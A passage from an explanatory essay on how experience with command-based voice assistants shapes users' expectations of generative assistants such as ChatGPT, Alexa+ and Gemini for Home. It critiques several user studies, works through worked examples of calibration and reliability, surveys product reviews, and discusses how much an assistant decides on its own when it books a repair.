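However, users didn't all form the same idea of voice assistants. Those in the German survey who often asked their assistant for help with decisions might bring high expectations to a language model.

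Expectations that come from a familiar name or device call for different remedies than those that come from phrasing habits or a general idea of an assistant. Renaming Alexa+ might lead its owners to reconsider what it can do, but it wouldn't help people who type keywords into ChatGPT. ChatGPT is useful for research because it shares no name or device with Alexa, so whatever people carry over to it must come from the other two sources.

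### A test with ChatGPT

Liu and colleagues come closest to a direct test. They recruited 540 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online jobs, and kept the 450 who passed their checks. About 93% of them were under 45. Participants said how often they used AI chatbots, search engines and older voice assistants such as Alexa and Cortana. They then rated how well ChatGPT could fulfil each of 18 purposes, such as finding a known item or getting help with writing, from "always" to "unlikely".

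Each person then spent up to 20 minutes with ChatGPT on one of six tasks, with 75 people per task. Three tasks were to judge whether to use AI in hiring, whether to put surveillance cameras in cities, and whether everyone could live a carbon-neutral life. The other three were to rank diets, home insulation materials or asthma apps. Everyone had to send at least four prompts and mark after each reply whether it had exceeded, met or fallen short of their expectations.

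People who used voice assistants more often tended to expect less of ChatGPT for four of the 18 purposes. Liu and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rho, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 (exactly opposite) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The four values ranged from −0.121 to −0.101, and the purposes included step-by-step instructions (−0.117) and support with decisions (−0.101). This pattern is consistent with people thinking of an assistant as something that runs errands.

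People who used search engines more often also had lower expectations of ChatGPT for summarising information from the web (−0.099) and from earlier in the conversation (−0.102). More frequent users of ChatGPT expected more of it on social and ethical questions (0.099) and on open-ended searches for items (0.097).

All these associations are very weak. Squaring rho gives the share of the variation in one ranking that goes along with the other, and for the strongest voice-assistant result this is

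$$
\rho^2 = (-0.121)^2 \approx 0.015
$$

or about 1.5%. To put it another way, take two participants at random. Very roughly, and ignoring ties, the heavier user of voice assistants would have the lower expectation 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the two things were unrelated.

The statistical strength of the results is also doubtful. Liu and colleagues state that the results remained significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sets a stricter standard when researchers run many tests at once. With 450 people, the four voice-assistant correlations have p-values of roughly 0.01 to 0.03. If the correction covered all 18 purposes, all four would pass only if the largest p-value were about 0.011 or less. Perhaps the researchers corrected for fewer tests.

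Even a solid correlation wouldn't show that voice assistants caused the low expectations. People chose for themselves how much to use the assistants, and heavy users may differ from light users in age, work or interest in technology. Also, only 5.5% of participants had never used a voice assistant, according to the study's table of prior use, and the later analyses grouped them with occasional users.

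The paper's text and table also give different figures for prior use. The share of participants who used ChatGPT never or occasionally is 37% in the text and 58% in the table. For weekly or more frequent use of search engines, the share is 85% in the text and 58% in the table. For daily use of voice assistants, it is 27% in the text and 22% in the table. These discrepancies are worrying because every result in the study depends on sorting people by how often they used these systems.

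### Did voice-assistant users write rigid prompts?

Liu and colleagues also conclude that frequent voice-assistant users treated ChatGPT like a command-based system, writing rigid prompts and adapting slowly. Their main measurements give this little support. The table gives medians for people who used each kind of system rarely or never, weekly, and daily. An asterisk marks rows where the three groups differed significantly on a Kruskal–Wallis test, which checks whether any group tends to rank higher than the others.

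| Measure (rarely or never / weekly / daily) | Chatbot use | Voice-assistant use | Search-engine use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds to write a prompt | 12.0 / 7.2 / 9.6 | 13.8 / 7.7 / 10.3* | 6.9 / 6.8 / 13.8* |
| Characters per prompt | 59 / 36 / 45* | 53 / 38 / 49 | 23 / 37 / 60* |
| Different words per prompt | 9.8 / 6.0 / 7.6* | 8.3 / 6.3 / 8.4 | 3.7 / 6.3 / 9.8* |
| Prompts per session | 5 / 4 / 4* | 5 / 4 / 4* | 4 / 4 / 4 |
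| Similarity between a person's prompts | 0.155 / 0.114 / 0.106* | 0.140 / 0.115 / 0.116 | 0.145 / 0.113 / 0.126 |
| Average rating of replies | 2.4 / 2.5 / 2.6* | 2.3 / 2.5 / 2.5* | 2.3 / 2.5 / 2.5 |
| Seconds spent reading a reply | 57 / 41 / 51* | 51 / 46 / 53 | 36 / 42 / 62* |

Prompt length, the number of different words and the similarity between prompts are the obvious measures of rigidity, but none differed significantly with voice-assistant use. The number of prompts did differ significantly, but participants had to write at least four, so a median of four means that at least half the group stopped as soon as the rules allowed. They may have done so out of a transactional habit from Alexa, or because they wanted to finish a paid job.

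The results for voice-assistant use also closely resemble those for chatbot use. In both, weekly users wrote the fastest and shortest prompts, and the number of prompts fell from five to four. Yet Liu and colleagues describe frequent chatbot users as flexible and frequent voice-assistant users as rigid. The most likely reason for the similar results is that many of the same people used both often. The analysis examines each kind of experience separately, so it can't distinguish their effects.

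The more detailed results don't support the claim either. Liu and colleagues write that frequent voice-assistant users changed their prompts less from one turn to the next, but they report turn-by-turn figures only for chatbot and search-engine use. They found no difference between voice-assistant groups in how closely prompts followed the wording of the task, yet they describe frequent users as "instruction-bound".

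Heavier voice-assistant use went with more similar prompts in one of the four task types, open-ended choices. Only the question about AI in hiring belongs to this type, so the result rests on 75 people. In the same task, the heavier users also wrote longer prompts with more distinct words and rated the replies higher. This does not fit well with the idea that they were using the short commands they would give a voice assistant.

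Word choice is better evidence of a command-like style. Daily voice-assistant users used the fewest hedges, such as "maybe", and the fewest conversational fillers, such as "well", which fits what people learned from Siri and Alexa. However, the measure is crude. It divides the number of listed words by the number of different words a person used, and the lists are broad. "Suggest" counts as a hedge even when someone is asking ChatGPT to suggest a diet, and "so" and "right" count as fillers wherever they occur.

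Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4 sort the prompts into categories. As conversations went on, frequent chatbot and search-engine users wrote more prompts that drew on earlier turns, while frequent voice-assistant users wrote more prompts with specific requests. The voice-assistant users might have kept the old habit of treating every request as separate. But the categories overlap. One example of a specific prompt is a request for more detail about "the real-time monitoring", which makes no sense without the earlier reply.

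### What the search-engine results add

Experience with search engines was more clearly associated with behaviour than experience with voice assistants. Daily searchers spent about twice as long on each prompt as people who rarely searched, wrote more than twice as much and spent longer reading the replies. They also made smaller changes to their prompts late in the conversation. Liu and colleagues measured the similarity of successive prompts by comparing numerical representations of their meaning. Between the third and fourth prompts, the median similarity score was 0.30 for daily searchers and 0.15 for those who searched least often.

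Liu and colleagues interpret this as the habit of refining a search query bit by bit. That is a plausible explanation for the small changes but not for the length of the prompts, since people who carried over keyword searching should have written less. Daily searchers also stayed closer to the wording of the task in their second, third and fourth prompts. Perhaps they were more careful workers, which would also explain the slow reading. The same caution applies to voice assistants, where the differences are smaller.

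### Low expectations and actual harm

A deeper problem with calling any of this functional fixedness is how Liu and colleagues measure it. They estimate fixedness from the correlation between people's past experience and what they expect or do, so any influence of experience counts, even one that makes expectations more accurate. The candle problem, by contrast, has a known solution, and researchers can count who misses it.

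Showing that frequent voice-assistant users underestimated ChatGPT would require comparing their expectations with what it did for them. The paper doesn't report this comparison, although a rough one is possible because participants rated how well ChatGPT had fulfilled each of the 18 purposes after the session. The paper also has no independent score for the quality of people's answers, only their own ratings of success. People who used voice assistants at least weekly rated their satisfaction with individual replies slightly higher than the rest did.

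Participants also adjusted. After a reply that fell short of their expectations, they wrote longer prompts with more distinct words, and took no longer to write them. Liu and colleagues note that adding detail is not the same as trying a new approach. Still, Luger and Sellen's participants did the opposite with Siri, cutting a request down until it worked. A single 20-minute session can't show whether the adjustment lasts.

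### The same expectation on different systems

Whether an expectation helps or hurts users depends on the system. *Investigating the effect of Mental Models in User Interaction* (Vanderlyn, Väth and Vu, 2024) compared three non-generative text chatbots that answered questions about business travel rules. One worked like a list of frequently asked questions and returned the single best match. Another followed a script and asked the user every question in it. The third was adaptive and skipped questions based on the user's wording.

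The researchers randomly assigned people to the chatbots and analysed data from 63 participants, 20 to 22 per chatbot. Before starting, participants rated eight statements about chatbots in general, including one that a chatbot can only recognise keywords or offer fixed options. Each participant then tried to find three pieces of information, such as how much they could claim for staying with a brother in France.

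Each of the eight expectations made a significant difference to at least one outcome, but the effects varied by chatbot. People who expected a long exchange succeeded less often with the question-and-answer chatbot and found it less usable. People who expected to be able to start with a vague question and get help narrowing it down did better with the scripted chatbot. The belief that a chatbot recognises only keywords affected how usable people found the adaptive and scripted chatbots and how reliable they found the scripted one, but made no significant difference with the question-and-answer chatbot. Vanderlyn and colleagues don't report the direction of these keyword effects.

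In the logs, some chatbot replies did not match what users said. One person said "hello" to the question-and-answer chatbot, which thanked them for using the service. When they politely asked for some information, it gave advice on checking the risks of a destination country. Another person asked the scripted chatbot how much they could claim for accommodation, and it asked what emergency they were experiencing.

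Vanderlyn and colleagues used loose statistical criteria. They counted participants as holding an expectation if they rated it 3 or higher on a five-point scale, where 3 meant that they neither agreed nor disagreed. Eight expectations, three chatbots and five outcomes make 120 possible comparisons, of which about six would be significant by chance. The study reports 27, so some of the effects are probably real, but any single result could be due to chance. Participants were also asked about their experience with chatbots but not with voice assistants, so the study shows that prior expectations matter but not where people got them.

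If the same principle holds for generative assistants, the keyword habit should be one of the less harmful habits to carry over, because a language model accepts both keywords and full sentences. It may also be slow to fade. After three conversations, the belief that chatbots recognise only keywords had hardly changed in any group, even among people using the adaptive chatbot, who found what they wanted 77% of the time. In contrast, among people who had used the question-and-answer chatbot, the belief that a chatbot could clarify a vague question fell by an average of 2.35 points on the five-point scale.

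## Misjudging reliability

A user can be too pessimistic about one aspect of an assistant's reliability and too optimistic about another. It helps to separate three judgements:

- Range: can the assistant do this kind of task at all?
- Consistency: will it do the task the same way next time?
- Correctness: is this particular answer right?

Expectations from command-based assistants may push these judgements in different directions. Someone used to asking Alexa for timers and weather forecasts may underestimate how much Alexa+ can do. The same person may overestimate its consistency, because a command that worked once usually worked again. They may also trust its answers too much, because the old Alexa didn't answer many of the questions it would have got wrong. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a theoretical paper, distinguishes over-perception of an AI's capability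 from under-perception. It uses a single parameter that a person sets too high or too low, which can't describe someone who makes both mistakes at once.

The evidence that people underestimate the range of what generative AI can do is weak, since the correlations in Liu and colleagues' ChatGPT study were small. The claim that people overestimate its consistency and correctness is inferred from how the two kinds of assistant work. But people with experience of unreliable voice assistants might instead trust a generative assistant too little. About a quarter of the exchanges that Mahmood and colleagues recorded with the old Alexa contained an error, and one of Cowan's participants would have checked that Siri had really set an alarm.

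### More right answers and more wrong ones

A better assistant can leave its users overconfident. Suppose someone asks an old assistant and a new one the same 100 questions.

| | Old assistant | New assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 40 | 0 |
| Right answers | 57 | 85 |
| Wrong answers | 3 | 15 |
| Share of answers that are right | 95% | 85% |

The new assistant is clearly more useful, with 28 more right answers, but its wrong answers have also risen from 3 to 15. Calibration is the match between how much a user trusts an output and how often such outputs are right. A user who learned to expect the old assistant's answers to be right 95% of the time was perfectly calibrated. If they trust the new assistant as much, they will expect 5 wrong answers in 100 but get 15.

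Suppose a voice assistant answers 60 of a user's 100 questions, getting 57 right, and refuses the other 40. A generative assistant then answers all 100 and gets 85 right. A user who still expects 95% accuracy overestimates the new assistant by 10 points overall, but the error could be larger on the questions the old one refused. If the new assistant also gets 57 of the original 60 right, it gets only 28 of the other 40 right, or 70%. The user's trust is then accurate for familiar questions, and checking a few of those would seem to confirm it, but it is 25 points too high for the questions that only the new assistant answers.

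Whether those extra answers are worth having depends on the cost of a mistake. Count a right answer as 1, a refusal as 0 and a wrong answer as −*c*. The new assistant is the better choice when

$$
85 - 15c > 57 - 3c, \quad \text{that is, when } c < \tfrac{28}{12} \approx 2.3
$$

The user gains by switching if a wrong answer does less than about 2.3 times as much harm as a right one does good. This condition probably holds for pub-quiz questions but not for questions about drug doses. A user who can spot some of the wrong answers can still gain by switching at a higher *c*.

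The 95% in the example is probably too high for the old assistant. In Mahmood and colleagues' recordings, 1,920 exchanges contained no error, and in 204 Alexa heard the request correctly but gave a wrong answer or did the wrong thing. Counting only these exchanges, about 90% of its responses were right. Most households ask for timers and music as well as facts, so this figure isn't an accuracy rate for questions. If the old assistant was wrong more often than in the example, its users had less reason to become overconfident.

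### The same request, day after day

Consistency matters most for commands that people repeat. In a second invented example, an assistant carries out 98% of commands correctly, and a household gives it 20 commands a day. If each command succeeds or fails independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in a day is

$$
1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 0.33
$$

So the household would have at least one failure on about one day in three. Over a week of 140 commands, the chance of at least one failure is about 94%. To keep the daily chance below 5%, the assistant would have to succeed on about 99.7% of commands. A success rate that sounds excellent for one request can therefore be irritating in a device that people use all day.

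The assumption that failures are independent fits a generative assistant better than a command-based one. If the 2% of commands that fail all used one phrase that never works, the household would soon stop using that phrase and have no more failures. In practice the difference is smaller, because command-based assistants also misheard people unpredictably.

A run of successes is also weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. Luger and Sellen's participants stopped checking routine alarms after several had worked. But an assistant that fails one time in ten has about a 35% chance of succeeding ten times in a row, so a user could stop checking after ten successes and still face one failure in every ten tasks, on average.

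### What users and testers report

Most of the praise for the new assistants is for how much they can do and how freely users can phrase requests. In Consumer Reports' late 2025 review, *Alexa+ Is the Upgrade Amazon’s Assistant Desperately Needed*, the writer could ask for "the light over the sink" without knowing its exact name. When he remarked that the bathroom was damp, Alexa+ turned on the extractor fan. It also set up an automation he described aloud, which turned on the backyard lights whenever a camera detected movement at night. The old Alexa had often failed to handle his five-year-old son's pauses and repeated words, but Alexa+ gave the boy long answers to almost everything he asked. Hood (2026), in *4 Reasons Why Alexa+ Is Actually Worth Paying For In 2026*, also lists more natural conversation among the benefits.

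In the same review, Alexa+'s initial success or failure at a task was a poor guide to its later performance. After the writer uploaded a photo of his mother's apple pie recipe, Alexa+ recalled the ingredients and measurements exactly. Two weeks later it didn't recognise the request and found the recipe only after more prompting. It also couldn't control a motorised kitchen curtain at first, but began to do so weeks later.

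Consumer Reports also found errors that a trusting user could easily have missed. Alexa+ gave the wrong day for a forecast snowstorm. When the writer tried to order an Uber, it got his home address and destination wrong, yet it gave the correct home address when he asked. A correct answer to a direct question is therefore weak evidence that an assistant will use the same information correctly in a task. The writer still preferred Alexa+ to the old version and began talking to his speakers much more often.

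Old habits can also make people overestimate an assistant's range when an upgrade drops something that used to work. Tom's Guide's *Alexa+ reviewer pans new AI*, a roundup of early reactions, includes a real case similar to the earlier fan example. A Reddit user said the old Alexa would turn on a fan for two hours on request, but Alexa+ didn't understand the command, so they had to build a routine for it. The same person liked the new conversations. Another reviewer in the roundup asked about the weather and got a song by the rapper Pitbull.

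9to5Mac's *Amazon’s rocky Alexa+ launch might justify Apple’s slow pace with next-gen Siri* describes a review by New York Times columnist Kevin Roose. Roose found the preview version of Alexa+ noticeably worse than the original Alexa at some basic tasks. The preview ignored requests to cancel an alarm and made up shopping recommendations. Amazon executives acknowledged that the product still had "edges to sand".

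These accounts describe early versions, and both companies have changed their products since. The reports on Gemini for Home from November 2026 are more current, and they conflict. On 17 November, Steele (2026) collected complaints about music in *Gemini for Home is botching simple Spotify requests*, most from the previous 24 hours. One person asked for the Beatles' "Yellow Submarine" and got an album called "Live in the Yellow Submarine". Another had set an alarm to play "Planet Caravan" by the band Black Sabbath and woke to an album called "Black Sabbath" by Ryan Adams. In August, Google had released an update meant to improve this kind of recognition.

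Six days later, Steele (2026) reported in *Gemini for Home is winning praise from new users* that the mood had changed after a year of mostly grievances. A Nest Mini owner who had resisted the upgrade and expected it to go badly was impressed by how quickly Gemini switched lights on and off. Slowness had been a common complaint. According to the news site Forkast, Jennifer Pattison Tuohy and Nilay Patel of The Verge's podcast had found Gemini for Home slower than Google Assistant. Forkast also cites Consumer Reports for the view that Alexa+ controls were buggy, but the Consumer Reports reviewer was criticizing the controls in the phone app and was enthusiastic about controlling his home by voice.

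*Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats* (Keverenge, 2026), published on 25 November, reports that Google has finished rolling out faster responses to common smart-home commands for its early-access users. Google has also fixed two bugs. Gemini sometimes lost track of the conversation when a person turned the living-room lights off and soon afterwards asked for them back on. It also sometimes said nothing was playing when someone asked it to stop the music, an error the person could notice because they could hear the music. Google plans to retire Assistant from home devices in August 2027, so households that prefer it have less than a year left to use it.

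None of these accounts gives a measured failure rate. Reviewers try a few dozen things in one home, and nobody can work out a failure rate from the number of online complaints. If a million households had the 98% assistant from the invented example, about 330,000 of them would have at least one failure on any given day, which could fill a forum with complaints. The forum might look the same if the success rate were 90%.

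A reader poll has similar limits. Walker (2026), in *Survey shows dropping Assistant for Gemini was one of Google's biggest blunders*, reports that only 13% of respondents considered Gemini an improvement on Assistant. The respondents were self-selected readers of an Android news site, and the question wasn't limited to home speakers. Walker himself complains about Gemini in the car, where he no longer trusts it to understand his commands or carry them out promptly. If his reaction is typical, a few months of failures can erode any confidence people had in the old assistant's consistency.

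### Telling right answers from wrong ones

It is harder to judge whether an answer is correct than whether a light came on. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people judge the correctness of a language model's answers. Each of 301 American participants saw 40 questions with the model's answers, usually with an explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Some groups saw multiple-choice questions from academic and professional subjects, answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2. Others saw trivia questions answered by a small version of GPT-4o.

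The researchers measured calibration with the expected calibration error. It sorts answers into bins by the confidence people expressed, then compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right:

$$
\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr|
$$

Here *B*ₘ is the set of answers in bin *m*, and *N* is the total number of answers. The user from the first invented example, who is 95% confident in every answer when 85% are right, has an error of 0.10. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, the error was about 0.29. People mostly erred by being too confident. The models' internal probabilities, which participants never saw, matched the models' accuracy much better.

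Even a well-calibrated user may not know which answers are wrong. If 85 of 100 answers are right, a user who is 85% confident in every answer has no calibration error but still can't tell which 15 are wrong. The ability to tell right answers from wrong ones is called discrimination. Steyvers and colleagues measured it with a statistic called AUC, the probability that a person is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Participants who saw ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60, while the models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same questions.

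In another set of experiments, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC for telling them apart was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with replies that contained only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Participants sensibly trusted an answer less when it began with such a phrase.

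Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording always matched the model's internal confidence, by selecting the responses in which it did. Calibration and discrimination improved, but people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't. Participants could see that an answer was doubtful, but most lacked the knowledge to replace it with a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

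The size of the overconfidence probably doesn't carry over to today's assistants. The researchers chose questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. Current models would do far better on the same questions, and a person who put the chance of a correct answer at 85% or 90% might not be overconfident. People's difficulty in telling right answers from wrong ones is more worrying, because it doesn't depend directly on how many answers are right. Mistakes may be harder to spot when a model makes fewer of them, although this experiment didn't test that.

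These findings are consistent with people carrying over from voice assistants the belief that an assistant answers only when it knows. But people who had never used Siri might do just as badly, since a fluent explanation of an unfamiliar subject is hard for anyone to assess. Steyvers and colleagues found no clear difference between people who thought they knew more about a subject and those who thought they knew less. They did not compare people by experience with voice assistants, so the results can't show whether that experience matters. All the answers were written, and listeners might find the task harder still if they can't look back over a spoken reply.

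### From one answer to the next

People can't test an assistant on everything, so they generalise from the answers they have seen. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) shows how this can make a better model perform worse in practice. In the paper's example, one model can do only arithmetic. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the easier single-variable calculus. The second model is at least as good on every question, but a user who sees it solve a hard calculus problem may reasonably conclude that it can do all mathematics. If they then ask it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of the answers will be wrong, while a user who has learned to give the first model only arithmetic gets no wrong answers.

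To study how people generalise, the researchers collected 18,972 examples through an online survey. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests. People didn't change their estimate for most randomly chosen pairs of questions, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that seemed likely to produce a change. They trained BERT, a small language model, to predict people's reactions. It predicted a change of belief 46% of the time on average after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

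Some of the failed generalisations would have been safe to make about a person. Llama-2 70B, a 2023 model from Meta, correctly worked out an economic quantity but then got basic arithmetic wrong. It also tracked one football player through several position swaps but failed an almost identical puzzle about another player. People who saw the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

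Vafa and colleagues then scored how well people's expectations matched the performance of eight models. Let *y* be 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let *b* be a person's belief that it will. The score for one question is

$$
\ell_\alpha(y,b) = yb + \alpha(1-y)(1-b)
$$

Users earn credit for high belief in the model when it is right and for low belief when it is wrong. The weight α sets how much the wrong answers count, and represents a user who relies on the model only when their belief is at least α/(1+α). In the invented example with 40 newly answered questions, if a wrong answer counts 2.3 times as much as a right one, the threshold is 70%, equal to the new assistant's accuracy on those questions.

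The table gives the scores for four of the models, averaged over many pairs of questions and rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Threshold | Alpaca 7B | Llama-2 70B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 matched expectations best when mistakes mattered little and worst when they mattered a great deal. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence, but the reversal is small. At the 99% threshold, nearly all the weight falls on questions the model got wrong, and judging by the scores, people would have given both GPT-4 and Alpaca a little over a 60% chance of being right on those questions. The rescaling also removes most of the advantage GPT-4 would otherwise get from making fewer mistakes. This part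 of the study uses BERT's predictions of people's beliefs, and all eight models are now old.

A safer reading is that people were about as confident in the strong model's mistakes as in the weak model's. That is still a problem for anyone who uses an assistant for important tasks.

Vafa and colleagues studied people in the aggregate and acknowledge that individuals may generalise differently. Experience with voice assistants could well be one source of such differences, but it might make people more cautious about generalising from one task to another. On the old Alexa, each function was separate, so users could not infer from a correct weather report that it could also give football scores. Someone who learned this should be slow to conclude that a model can do arithmetic because it can do economics. The same person might be too quick to assume that a request will work again because it worked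 once. The survey did not test that second kind of prediction.

People may also be relying on their experience of other people when they judge a model. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants made a series of decisions and predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a person's behalf. On average, their predictions were substantially closer to the human participants' choices than to GPT-4o's. The experiment concerned choices rather than factual accuracy. But a person who can work out an economic quantity can usually add, so expecting the same of a model would produce the kind of mistake that Vafa and colleagues found.

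### Separate expectations for separate tools

An interview study gives some evidence that people who distrust one talking or chatting machine don't always distrust another, so low expectations of Alexa may not spread to them all. In *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior* (Wardle, Urbani and Wang, 2025), 27 people aged 19 to 80 thought aloud as they looked up health information in 2024, before Alexa+. Everyone investigated whether the herbal remedy St John's wort works for depression, then a question of their own, such as how to treat a jellyfish sting. They used Google, which had just begun to include AI-written summaries (AI Overviews) in its results, then ChatGPT, mostly version 3.5, and finally Alexa.

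Seventeen of the 27 participants said they wouldn't normally ask Alexa such questions, and eight called short spoken answers convenient for simple or low-stakes requests. Earlier users had learned much the same about what command-based assistants could do. Yet 23 praised something about ChatGPT's format or efficiency. Despite their low opinion of Alexa, most of the ten who had never used a language model soon began exploring what ChatGPT could do, rewording their prompts and trying a more conversational style.

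Participants were also wary of ChatGPT. Two-thirds worried that it gave no sources. Many were sceptical of information from AI tools, but 15 said they would use it if it helped them investigate further. One participant said that ChatGPT was sometimes very accurate and sometimes very wrong, and that they usually checked its claims on Google. Nobody stopped searching at the AI Overview, and five people said they skipped it. Participants seem to have been well calibrated, at least in intention, since they found the tools useful and still planned to check the output.

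The researchers recruited acquaintances and people they met through local groups, and three-quarters had at least an undergraduate degree. People may also check more carefully, or say they will, when a researcher is sitting beside them. All participants tried Alexa after ChatGPT, so its short answers and broken links may have seemed worse by comparison. The two tools also had different names and looked nothing alike, which made it easy to keep separate expectations for each. An Echo owner whose Alexa becomes Alexa+ has fewer cues to tell the two apart.

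Some of the ways participants judged answers were also less reliable than they seemed. About half trusted information more when it matched something they had already seen or heard, but agreement between ChatGPT and a search page is poor confirmation if both draw on the same websites. ChatGPT and AI Overviews now link to sources, which removes the most common complaint in the study. Keverenge reports that Google is adding a "Sources" button to Gemini's answers on supported smart displays. Speakers without a screen can't display such a button.

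## Misjudging agency

Agency here means how much a system decides for itself between a request and its result. A light switch has none, while a travel agent asked for "somewhere warm in March" has a lot. An assistant "decides" something when its software settles a point the user left open. Neither word implies anything about consciousness.

Command-based assistants also required choices, but their developers made most of them in advance. If a taxi skill used one taxi firm, everyone who opened the skill got that firm. A generative assistant makes more of these choices during the task, so the outcome can differ between households or from one day to the next.

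| | Command-based assistant | Generative assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts | The user, apart from alarms, reminders and routines the user has set up | Usually the user, but the assistant may open with a suggestion |
| Who picks the steps | The developer, in advance | Often the model, which writes tool calls as it goes |
| Actions per request | Usually one, or a fixed series in a routine | One or several, depending partly on what the earlier steps turn up |
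| What it remembers | Mainly settings, lists and contacts | Also earlier conversations, preferences and documents |
| Other companies | The user often opens their skills by name | The model may bring them in without the user naming them |

Amazon says that Alexa+ has information about what its customers have bought, where they have things delivered and how they like to pay, and that it can continue a conversation from a speaker on a phone or in the car. The more information an assistant already has about a user, the fewer questions it has to ask. That saves time, but when the assistant skips a question, it makes a decision the user doesn't see.

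### Booking a repair

Amazon's example of delegation is getting a broken oven repaired. Alexa+ would go online, find a repairer through Thumbtack (a marketplace for local tradespeople), log in, arrange the repair and report back. Amazon says there is "no need to supervise or intervene". The company still described this in the future tense when it updated the announcement in July 2026, so the example is better evidence of Amazon's plans for Alexa+ than of what it does now.

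Amazon gives only the outline, but anyone making such a booking has to settle certain points. Suppose the owner says, "Get my oven fixed." The last column shows whether a user who thinks of the assistant as carrying out commands would expect it to decide anything at each step.

| Step | What the assistant has to settle | Would the user expect a decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret the request | Whether to book straight away or first check the warranty and the price of a new oven | No |
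| Search | Where to look, given that a marketplace lists only some of the local firms | No |
| Choose a firm | Whether price, ratings or an early appointment matters most | No |
| Share details | What to pass on besides the address, such as a phone number or the hours when someone is at home | Partly, since the repairer obviously needs the address |
| Book | Which day to take and what call-out fee to accept | Partly, since the owner asked for a booking but set no terms |
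| Report back | Which of these choices to mention | No |

The owner can dislike the result even if none of these decisions is wrong. If the owner would agree with each of the six decisions 90% of the time, and the decisions are independent, the chance of agreeing with all six is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. The other 47% of bookings would include at least one choice the owner would have made differently, even though an oven repairer comes every time.

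A repair skill on a command-based voice assistant would probably have asked for the appliance, the day and the postcode one after another. This would have been tedious, but each question would have made it clear that the user had something to decide. A generative assistant that asks for approval before it books returns some of those decisions to the user.

Many people would happily delegate all six, and that isn't irrational. They misjudge the assistant's agency only if they don't realise there was anything to delegate.

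### What assistants do now

Apple released its rebuilt assistant, Siri AI, on 14 September 2026. It can use information from the screen and from a person's messages and photos, and it can act across apps. MacRumors reports that it also accepts several tasks in one request. According to PhoneArena, Apple says people make more than 2.5 billion Siri requests a day, but this figure doesn't show how many go beyond simple commands such as setting a timer.

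Alexa+ can already order an Uber or buy tickets through Ticketmaster. In July, Amazon introduced a wallet for voice purchases and support for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to outside services (iClarified, *Amazon Unveils AI-Powered Smart Home Toolkit, MCP Integrations for Alexa+*, 2026). In October, it added holiday bookings through the travel company eDreams ODIGEO (Wilmot, *Your Echo smart speaker can now book your holiday*, 2026). Later that month, Amazon (2026) announced a version of its Echo Studio speaker with a camera, so a customer can hold up a cereal box and Alexa can recognise it and help reorder it.

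Amazon has also been working on a more ambitious project called Moonraker, which would let Alexa carry out several linked actions from a single request. In July, Business Insider reported on internal planning documents that projected a cost of more than $100 million for graphics processors in 2026 alone. One of the documents raised the possibility of delaying the project or scaling it back. The Next Web's *Amazon’s secret ‘Moonraker’ project pushes Alexa into the AI-agent race* adds that engineers tested it with one of Anthropic's Sonnet models. Bonggolto (2026) notes in *Amazon's next Alexa upgrade could handle complex tasks* that Amazon had not announced Moonraker at that point and declined to comment.

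Agency is better measured by how much a request leaves unsaid than by how many actions it takes. The example in both reports is a request to book a ride and text a friend. This takes two actions, but the user has named both, so Alexa has fairly little left to decide. Wilmot's sample request for the holiday service, "Book me a 3-day stint in Benidorm", sounds like a single command but leaves open the dates, the flights, the hotel and the price, though Alexa+ may well ask about some of these.

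Assistants do much less without a request. Amazon's examples for Alexa+ are suggestions, such as leaving early because traffic is heavy or buying a gift now that it is on sale. Its shopping assistant can go further and automate routine purchases. Google's *Gemini for Home* calls the new household assistant a "proactive partner", but explains this as interpreting the intent behind people's requests, so someone still has to ask. Engadget's *Google updates Gemini for Home with AI-powered camera automations* reports that Google has since added such automations. Automations normally run without a new request each time, but they follow rules the household has agreed to. So for now, "unprompted" mostly means a suggestion or an action the user has approved in advance, and the larger change is in how much an assistant decides after someone has asked.

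It is hard to say how many people use these features. Amazon reported in October that "hundreds of millions" of customers were using "the new Alexa experiences", but that may include people who use Alexa in Amazon's shopping app rather than on a speaker. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has said that customers place three times as many orders through Alexa+ as before. An order matters more than a question about the weather because it spends money, but the figure doesn't separate people who named a product from people who let Alexa pick one.

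### A switch or a mind

People can underestimate or overestimate an assistant's agency. They can treat it like a switch and assume that it only carried out their request. Or they can believe it has a mind, with intentions and perhaps loyalty to them.

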